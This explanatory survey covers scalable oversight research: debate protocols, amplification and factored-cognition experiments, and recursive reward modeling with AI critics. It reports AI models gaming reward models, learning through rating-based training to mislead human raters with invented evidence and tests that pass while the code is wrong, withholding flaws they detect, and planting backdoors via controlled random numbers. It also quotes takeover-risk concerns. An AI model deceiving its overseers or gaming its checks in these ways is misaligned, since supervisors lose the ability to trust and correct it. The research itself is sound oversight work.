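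The researchers who described obfuscated arguments in debate expected the same limit to apply to amplification. One of them explained why in a reply to a reader. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the AI cannot answer. Its answers to those may be wrong, and nobody can tell the resulting tree of questions from a good one without going through all of it. Amplification has no opponent who benefits from this, but it also has nobody whose job is to object. The problem would remain even if people turned out to be good at splitting questions.

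Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either look for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking it through debate. Most later work on the problem has taken the first approach.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the repeated splitting. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time. Older methods for checking the work of a powerful computer need an exact mathematical description of the task, which nobody has for human judgment. In its simplest form, their debate goes as follows:

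1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it isn't.

The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It needs only a little more computation than the task itself takes, and the number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with the length of the task. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the honest debater and the judge.

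People do not always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75 percent of raters would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

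This version needs a further condition, because many tiny errors in Alice's predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The number K measures this danger. If every predicted probability shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by up to K points. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K. With the constants in the proof, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Better constants may well be possible, but the number of ratings can be impractically large even though it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

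Obfuscation fails in this game because Alice has to write down her complete argument, so Bob will see the false step if he can judge each one. The drawback is that the argument must be one a person could have checked with enough time. For a large computer program, that means documenting how and why every part works. The theorem therefore covers the same problems that Barnes and Christiano had left within debate's reach. When human judgment is uncertain, this class of problems is a version of the complexity class MA. The paper's conclusion leaves open whether some intermediate method could go further.

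*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, considers an AI that can solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the solution. Suppose the AI needs 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so that a complete explanation has a million. If one debater, Alice, writes out her 1,000 steps and then explains only the one that her opponent, Bob, disputes, she writes 2,000. But if neither debater is sure about some of the steps, Alice can guess the answers. When exactly one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and Bob doesn't know which, he has to examine them all, and the saving disappears. The post proposes letting Bob set Alice similar problems to which he knows the answers, so that she has to show she can solve problems of that kind. It concedes that this works in some cases and fails in others.

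### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) that a judge needs to read very little to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can settle in theory, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, about 20 are enough.

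The method again relies on pointing to a single place. Alice writes out the whole calculation, including the one the judge would have made to decide the debate. Bob gives the location of an alleged mistake. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, namely the result Alice wrote there and the two values it depends on. Twenty bits are enough to point to one of a million places, which explains the figure. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires reading at least log₂ n bits.

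The result strengthens the case that human attention need not be the bottleneck. It doesn't address obfuscated arguments, because it again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computation as an open problem.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate addresses the case where Bob can't find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require him to find it. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

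1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they hang together, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
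6. In the last round, human judgment settles the claim that remains.

Alice predicts the direction of Bob's error. If his probability for a claim does not fit the probabilities he then gives its subclaims, or the human verdict at the end, she earns points for a correct prediction and loses points for a wrong one. Bob's score is the negative of hers, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones.

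Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his view that the main claim is false, and it gives each subclaim a 75 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 75 percent is too low. She gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0). To gain on average, she would need to know where her own error is, and then Bob, as an equally able debater, could know it too.

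The theorem makes two promises:

- **Honest Alice wins.** If Alice can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable (a condition explained below), she can secure a minimum average score against any Bob, however powerful. A Bob who gives false probabilities must at some point contradict either himself or the human judge. Because later rounds count for more, her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.
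- **Dishonest Alice does not.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average score low if she often answers wrongly. He needs somewhat more computation than she does, but not vastly more. This holds even if her argument is unstable and full of obfuscation.

The second promise has three limits. Bob's computation grows by a factor of 8 with every additional subclaim per round. The factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee also covers only average scores over many questions, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. Most importantly, the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody could run the procedure that constructs it, because every step needs the true answers. Training has to find such a strategy another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues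 recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a nearly optimal reply.

They also name Alice's average score after training as a sign of success. If it is close to the minimum for an honest player, she is answering correctly on nearly all questions. If no stable argument is available, it will fall below a known threshold. Few other conditions in the debate literature come with a measurement that does not require knowing the right answers.

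### What stability rules out

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can cause only small errors about its conclusion. More precisely, if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ times ε, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is.

In the paper's example, the question is whether a majority of studies supports a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong. Bob can therefore reverse the conclusion only by casting at least 25 percent doubt on each favorable study, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, Bob can reverse the conclusion with one percent doubt about each step by claiming that exactly one unspecified step is wrong, so ρ is 100.

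The same reply that protects an honest Bob against an obfuscated argument thus lets a dishonest Bob defeat a correct one. He says that the conclusion is false and that one of the 100 steps must be wrong. All the steps are true, but honest Alice can show the judge only that each of his probabilities is off by one percentage point. She may be right and still receive almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, since their method cannot distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable.

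Fragility also slows training. The number of debates needed for a useful signal grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds, so with ρ = 4 and five rounds it is about 1,000. For a proof in which every step is necessary, the method does no better than checking steps at random.

The theorem published in June 2025 was wrong. It defined stability with conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is, given the earlier ones), and the proof did not work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and joined the paper as authors. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

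Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work for a wider audience, reported a proof that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It left open when people can find such evidence and whether a judge can tell that the pieces really are independent. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case uses this protocol, accept that the protocol would not be very useful if stability failed for many relevant questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations.

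A similar condition appears in work that drops the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and have a single AI prove its result to the judge instead. This can't work for every task, because other researchers have proved that if a result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same when a small share of the human answers is wrong. If that share is one percent, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks. They argue that the assumption is natural because human judgment is unreliable anyway, and that asking several people and taking the majority can often make a task robust in this way. Barnes and Christiano had already made an exception for robust arguments in 2020.

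### Whether the theorem should change minds

Barnes, commenting under the June 2025 summary, was impressed by the mathematics but did not consider it "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem". She found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed its authors would change it, but the July 2026 version has the same title.

Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the UK AI Security Institute, disagreed. He thought the work should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, since it showed that dishonest arguments need not win. Barnes replied that she had never doubted this, because a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original post had asked how to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

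Both are right about the theorem, which protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but does not help honest arguments that resemble them. How much this matters depends on how many true and important conclusions can be supported only by fragile arguments. If there are many, an AI trained with this method gets no reward for giving those answers, and its developer will be tempted to use a less careful method.

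Barnes said two things could still make her optimistic. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, because they are hard to build for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She conceded that the debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second would be a protocol that can detect when debaters understand a subject well enough to find any flaw quickly. In the RSA example, debaters who know mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but they have no such shortcut for the factors.

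Irving, an inventor of debate, agreed with Barnes's assessment. He added that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that too little detailed empirical work had followed as a result. The favorable results of those years, such as the gains from debates about hidden stories, are therefore not evidence that obfuscation is rare. Barnes suggested running fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained judges, and testing whether the method gives the correct answer with very high reliability instead of whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin.

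Irving also said explicitly that the theorem depends on matched debaters. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, he answered that the two must be similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is much stronger, she will probably find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### The missing experiment

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving worked at the time, wrote in its research agenda that, according to theory, obfuscated arguments will prevent debate from converging to approximate honesty. In a later call for research proposals, it listed a dataset of debate questions for studying this problem as work still to be done.

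Guan and Hou's attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, the only one published, didn't get far enough to test the method. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models gave the verdicts in the last round. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent without a clear upward trend. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average score stayed negative or near zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50 percent even though it had the passage.

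Guan and Hou write that their result does not refute the method. They call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, which is hard to reconcile with the limitations they list, including tiny models, shallow debates and little computing power. The largest model took four days to complete 120 training steps. They built no arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation, so their result is evidence about how hard the protocol is to train, but not about whether it solves the problem it was designed for.

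The more successful debate experiments of 2026, by Kenton and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment, used tasks with checkable answers to measure whether optimizing the solver made it more accurate or only better at fooling the judge. Neither group tried to create arguments containing an error that the critic knows exists but cannot find.

A direct test would need long arguments for false conclusions, debaters who know the conclusions are false, and honest arguments of the same length for comparison. Researchers could count how often the judge rejects the dishonest arguments and how often the judge rejects the honest ones. Pfau suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with the proof visible to the debaters but not the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is the natural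 one. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that debate.

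## Amplification: whether hard questions can be split into parts people can answer

Amplification works only if people can break a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers into something better than a single copy of the AI could produce. Christiano and colleagues called this their key assumption in their 2018 paper. Small mistakes must also not grow as the process repeats, because each version of the AI learns from answers that the previous version helped to produce. The paper mentions such errors only in an appendix, but Christiano discussed them at more length in blog posts.

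The paper's main argument for the key assumption is that organizations often outperform individuals. Copies of an AI should be easier to organize than employees, since they can work one after another and have no politics or conflicting preferences. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a copy in amplification may see only its own subquestion. Members of a real team usually know what the whole task is, as Goldhaber and Evans (2020) point out in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

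### Five puzzles with a program in the person's place

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after, for example, 40 shuffles. A hand-written program, standing in for the person, splits this into two questions for the model, first where the item is after 20 shuffles and then where an item in that position goes after 20 more. The other puzzles included finding the distance between two points in a network and working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions.

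The models learned almost as fast as models trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. If learning to split questions also takes far fewer examples than learning to answer them in real tasks, amplification would need much less of a person's time than direct training.

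The appendix shows how errors on easier questions lead to errors on harder ones. The model was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate on hard questions than the model was on questions one level easier, because it needed several of the model's answers to be right at once. On these puzzles, further training reduced the losses in accuracy. The program also never split a question badly, and it returned a question mark when the model's answers were inconsistent. A person would make mistakes and might not notice the inconsistency.

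The experiments also left out a practical difficulty. The AI has to be trained on every kind of subquestion people will ask it, as well as the questions they care about. In the puzzles, one set of questions covered both, but for real tasks the developer would have to put together such a set.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each question is split into four, and this is repeated for three levels. The tree then has 85 questions (1 + 4 + 16 + 64). If each question has a 1 percent chance of being answered wrong, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the final answer is right 43 percent of the time (0.99^85). With two more levels, the tree has 1,365 questions and the chance of a right answer is about one in a million.

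The obvious remedy is to give each question to several copies and let them vote. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the general problem of combining several agents that usually behave well into a group that does so more reliably. If three copies are each wrong on 1 percent of questions and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are wrong on the same question only about 3 times in 10,000. The table compares this with a case in which 0.2 percent of questions mislead every copy and each copy independently gets 0.8 percent of the remaining questions wrong, so a single copy is still wrong about 1 percent of the time.

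| Who answers each question | Wrong answers per question | Tree of 85 is right | Tree of 1,365 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 43% | About one in a million |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 0.03% | 97% | 67% |
| Majority of three, some shared mistakes | 0.22% | 83% | 5% |
| Any number of voters, some shared mistakes | At least 0.2% | At most 84% | At most 7% |

Adding voters corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones. Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on a question that most people get wrong. If each voter is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time. The example is pessimistic because it assumes that one mistake ruins the whole answer. A comparison of two transit designs could still be right despite a bad estimate of construction noise.

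Christiano also saw that when agents give different answers, they must be able to recognize the good ones. If there are 99 acceptable answers and one bad one, and the agents with acceptable answers cannot agree on one, voting does not make the bad answer less likely. The agents must be about equally able too, because a malicious agent much smarter than the others could steer them.

### Copies that fail together

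In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano considers "attacks", inputs that would make every copy of a person misbehave. For example, a clever argument might convince the person to sabotage the group, and it would convince all ten copies if ten saw it. As a defense, he proposes splitting the input so finely that no copy sees the whole argument. This works only if the simplest attack is more complicated than the simplest pieces.

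Christiano attached numbers to this condition. A person who makes up a query every 30 seconds, working full time, produces about 200,000 a year. He thought a dedicated team that looked for attacks instead of sampling blindly could check whether a random set of 100 million queries contains an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million queries would contain no attacks and unsafe assuming the same of 10^30, and he did not know where in between the attacks would begin. The lower end of this range is therefore unusually easy to test.

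Splitting questions this finely makes the group less capable. Someone who translates French well may be able to use that skill only by reading and translating whole sentences. If no copy sees more than a few words, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Christiano proposed accepting such losses, provided the group could recover the knowledge from outside sources.

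He then asked whether people restricted to the billion most common questions would still be *universal*, meaning that large enough groups of them could become arbitrarily smart instead of getting stuck. He did not settle this. Hubinger gives a case where the answer would be no. If hard problems need intuitive flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, amplification will produce a weaker AI than other methods. He adds that the people can be trained, so amplification doesn't depend on what an average person can do.

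Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He thought that Christiano's answers to individual problems made other problems worse, and that no single setup solved them all. For example, small pieces protect against attacks but destroy skills, and large pieces do the reverse. Christiano's hope depends on a size that does well enough on both, and neither he nor Yudkowsky showed whether one exists.

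Irving and colleagues pointed out a different limit in the debate paper. In ordinary amplification, the AI learns to ask subquestions by imitating people. If a question has too many possible subquestions, people may be unable to choose the ones that would expose a wrong answer. A debater can find them because it is trained to win. For example, to choose a vacation spot from a thousand places, a debate needs only two moves, a proposal and a better alternative, while amplification has to split the list repeatedly. Debate loses this advantage if developers train the AI that asks the subquestions to catch wrong answers from the AI that answers them, but then people no longer control how the question is split.

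### What people could do with fragments

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, ran most of the early experiments with people. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving complex problems through small, self-contained pieces of thinking.

The relay experiment described by Goldhaber and Evans ran from September to November 2018, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper. 103 programmers volunteered to work on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a problem and then passed notes and code to the next. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four of the 40.

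The longest chain had 41 players with ten minutes each, and none of them found the one wrong line of code that remained at the end. One participant later wrote that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole turn to read. This participant made the most progress when a previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than working alone. That is fair, since most players had little practice and the effort was spread thinly over many problems. The relay also provides little evidence about amplification itself, because players worked in sequence and could all see the original problem, rather than answering separate subquestions arranged in a tree.

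Ought's next experiments did use trees. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), participants had first tried to complete tasks by splitting them, but any interesting task required an enormous tree. From March 2019, they split the judging of answers instead. A judge had to decide which of two experts was giving the honest answer to a question such as what a critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the critic's review, and could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question went to a different judge, who again chose between an honest and a dishonest answer.

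These trees grew too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the game much more like a debate. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Participants had not discovered good general strategies by playing. Even skilled people made avoidable mistakes, so Ought planned to have several people do each piece of work and vote.

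### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) published its most detailed results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from quotations, with or without subclaims in between, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments.

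| What the argument contained | Verdicts that were right | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 55% | 8% | 100% (2 of 2) |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

The differences are smaller than they look. Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, and Ought chose the best cutoffs for each row after seeing the data. With three other reasonable cutoffs, verdicts based on the longest arguments were correct 55 to 67 percent of the time. Ought said it could not tell whether splitting a claim into subclaims worked better than showing judges the quotations directly. Amplification depends on that comparison, which measures what the splitting adds.

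Judges often made the same mistakes, and they tended to believe claims, including false ones. Under one fixed cutoff, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which is consistent with the claim, but elsewhere the review made clear that they were older, and no short quotation corrected the impression. Ought's best cutoff for the longest arguments gave the most skeptical judge of each step nearly a veto, which makes sense if most judges make the same mistake.

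Ought's employees knew the purpose of the experiment and wrote both the claims and the supporting arguments. They chose claims that suited small trees, and participants sometimes judged several steps of one argument. Ought disclosed these limitations and concluded that the method could identify some bad arguments but was brittle. It expected larger trees, better rebuttals and clearer instructions to help, and hoped that an argument with five levels would eventually outperform one with two.

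In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the researcher Wei Dai found the results inconclusive and asked what had become of the further experiments. Nobody had replied there. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the key assumption, and the failures they recorded could come from the participants, the software or the choice of task as easily as from splitting the questions.

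### Splitting by language models

Ought also tried to automate the splitting in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The system broke up questions, such as which school attended by Ernest Rutherford was founded last, searched Google for answers to the parts and combined the results. It answered about 30 percent correctly. On estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, GPT-2 chose the same steps as a person only 15 percent of the time. Ought called this weak evidence in favor of training language models to split questions. Models have improved so much since then that these numbers have little bearing on today's systems.

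Recent debate experiments give some reason for caution about splitting and voting. Kenton and colleagues' short numbered steps did not make supervision easier, and Guan and Hou's small models split claims badly. Carro and colleagues' larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones, as one would expect if copies share their mistakes. None of these experiments tested amplification. A proper test would have a model answer questions with and without help from its own copies, train on the better answers, and check against known answers whether the gain lasts for several rounds.

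### Where Christiano went next

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano was still relatively optimistic about amplification. He said his views on AI safety in general could change depending on how institutions solve similar problems, whether AIs become deceptive and respond to simple oversight, and how fast alignment research progresses. Only the first bears on whether groups can solve problems that individuals can't.

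Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him that December. His work there turned to eliciting what models know, which means getting a model to report what it has learned even when people could not work it out themselves. This addresses the case that amplification handles worst, because an amplified AI learns only conclusions that people and its own copies can assemble from pieces, while a model trained on data may reach conclusions in ways that nobody can split up.

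ARC has since moved further from relying on human judgment. One of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity in an overview published by ARC, describes a plan that doesn't require people to break questions into parts. The plan is to detect structure as a model acquires it during training, use that structure to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

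In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He was warning about how developers train AI now, not assessing amplification.

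In an interview the same month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hoped AIs would find the solution themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could go badly even if the AIs do not try to sabotage the research. Someone still has to turn their findings into one estimate of whether the next model is safe, and the paper warns that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong.

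## Reward modeling: whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Amplification requires people to split a hard question into parts, while reward modeling only requires them to judge the result. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help them judge it. Both versions of reward modeling fail on any task where judging an answer is as hard as producing one.

### The two assumptions of 2018

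Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can use feedback to learn accurately enough what the user wants. They argued that most people learn to read other people's intentions, and that machine learning can handle concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what a cat looks like, given enough labeled pictures. They also assumed that, for many of the tasks people care about, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. "Easier" could mean that judging takes less labor or fewer insights. Where this holds, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves.

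*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction* warns that success is "not guaranteed" and that its proposal should not be read as a plan that achieves alignment if carried out.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also gives an exception to its assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so producing one takes no effort, but checking it can mean working out the whole question. The paper suggests that asking for an explanation as well would restore the assumption, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. The physics debates of 2020 later cast doubt on this, because the judges could not tell a sound long explanation from one with a hidden error.

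Complexity theory offers some support, since a solution to a huge sudoku is easier to check than to find. However, nobody knows a quick way to check that a sudoku has no solution. Reviewing an AI's work often resembles this harder case, because a reviewer can confirm a bug that someone points out but usually needs to know that no serious bugs remain.

Recursive reward modeling also requires the user to divide the evaluation among assistants without leaving anything out, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. The paper proposes that one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for gaps.

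Leike and colleagues thought reward gaming, in which the agent exploits errors in the reward model, was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They gave an example from Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game collapsed. The reward model had learned to judge play, but not accurately enough to keep the new agent from exploiting its errors.

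### The exceptions Leike named in 2022

Jan Leike, the lead author of the 2018 paper, became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021. In December 2022 he defended the second assumption at length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also looked for cases where the principle fails:

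- **Signatures.** Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature.
- **Encryption.** Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether some block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.
- **Nutritional supplements.** Buyers would need a laboratory to find out what a pill contains, and low-quality products often flood the market.

Answers designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Leike's example is a malicious AI that writes training code and secretly controls the random numbers the code uses. This is enough to plant a backdoor in the resulting model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will approve the code.

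The other case is code that people must review before running, because it might attack the computer it runs on. Leike left open whether reviewing such code is easier than writing it. He suspected that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw, and cited Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs will behave.

Sports and phones provide little evidence about these two cases. A losing team can't make the scoreboard show a win, but an AI rewarded by a reviewer gains by looking better than it is. The supplement market is a closer comparison, and buyers there do badly.

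### Critics that help people check

AI assistance should make judging easier because people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find one. Leike and other researchers at OpenAI tested this in a 2022 paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by training models to criticize summaries and showing the criticisms to people who were looking for flaws. According to Leike's essay, people found 50 percent more flaws with the criticisms than without them.

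He found this result surprisingly strong, since the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He also offered two less flattering explanations, that the raters may not have been very careful or that a fairly weak model may still be good at noticing random flaws. In either case, the gain would be smaller with careful experts.

In a talk, Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explained how to measure such help on tasks too difficult for people to judge directly:

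1. Take a real question and an AI's answer to it.
2. Have a person or an AI add a subtle flaw to a copy of the answer.
3. Show each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy, but not both.
4. Let some evaluators work alone and others with an assistant, and count how often each group finds the flaw.

The method requires knowing only that the altered copy is worse than the original answer, not whether the original was perfect. An audience member objected that the assistant might recognize the tampering because altered text looks unnatural, without understanding what is wrong with it. Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out.

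*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Nat McAleese and colleagues, studied model-written criticism of code rather than summaries. The team trained a critic model partly on bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose. For naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, but it sometimes invented bugs. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

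The hundreds of missed errors show that unaided checking was already failing on ordinary code. During training, a reviewer who believes an invented bug is real teaches the model to avoid correct code.

### Flaws a model detects but does not report

A critic helps only with the flaws it mentions. Leike's team therefore compared the flaws a model can detect with those it points out, and called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. They trained the model as a discriminator on answers that people had marked as good or flawed, then asked it to criticize the same answers. Leike argued that a model could hardly hide relevant knowledge from this training, which would pick up any simple signal inside the model that predicts the mark.

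Suppose that 100 answers each contain one flaw. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers the discriminator detects | 80 | 90 |
| Flaws the model explains so that a person can confirm them | 65 | 75 |
| Discriminator-critique gap | 15 | 15 |
| Flawed answers that people miss if they rely on the criticisms | 35 | 25 |
| Share of the missed answers that the model had detected | 43% | 60% |

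The larger model is the better critic, and people who use it miss fewer flaws. But the model could have pointed out a larger share of the flaws they still miss. If this trend continued, the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that the AI can detect but its supervisors miss.

Leike described the gap in the 2022 paper as "surprisingly small". His team then struggled to produce a clear example of the problem, both in toy tasks and in a set of programs made for the purpose. He asked why, if getting models to reveal what they know were a serious problem, it was so hard to demonstrate. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

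The gap is one of the few conditions in this literature that researchers can measure, but Leike did not say how large it would have to be to count against the method. A gap may also appear because the discriminator flags answers for their style, in which case the model has no knowledge to report. Training the discriminator requires people to already know which answers are flawed, so researchers can't measure the gap on the tasks that worry them most.

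Leike considered what to do if a model has a reliable intuition that it cannot explain. For example, it might write a program that works only if a certain number is prime, without giving evidence that it is. An assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the reviewer then throws the program away, whether or not the number is prime. This is safe but wasteful, because people have to use slower code or do the job themselves. He thought this waste mattered less for an AI that does alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market.

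### When ratings reward convincing mistakes

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that training on human ratings teaches a model to avoid the mistakes people would find. The model might generalize this to avoiding only mistakes that people can find, when developers want it to avoid every mistake it knows about.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on ratings for two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the story questions and 18 for the programs. The models learned to choose or invent supporting evidence, and to write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests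 people were likely to try.

The researchers had not told the models to deceive anyone, so the adversarial case that Leike had treated as a caveat in 2022 arose from ordinary training. The result is strong evidence against relying on quick, unaided checks. It is weaker evidence against recursive reward modeling, because these raters had no AI critic and might have done better with more time. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a weaker AI judge and found the same pattern, which adding a critic largely prevented.

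### How far the method has to reach

Leike lowered the goal between 2018 and 2022. The 2018 paper's goal was to find methods that keep working for superhuman agents in a wide variety of domains, and it called anything less a stopgap. In the 2022 essay, he wrote that recursive reward modeling won't scale indefinitely and doesn't need to. It only has to scale far enough for people to supervise a large amount of alignment research by AI, which would then find better methods. OpenAI made this plan the basis of its Superalignment project in 2023.

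A research assistant is in some ways easier to supervise than a general agent. It can lack knowledge of biology, work without internet access and keep no memory between tasks. It can even have a discriminator-critique gap, as long as people have another way to find the flaws. But Leike noted that its output needs closer scrutiny than most, because the research would shape the next generation of AI and so gives an AI a way to gain power.

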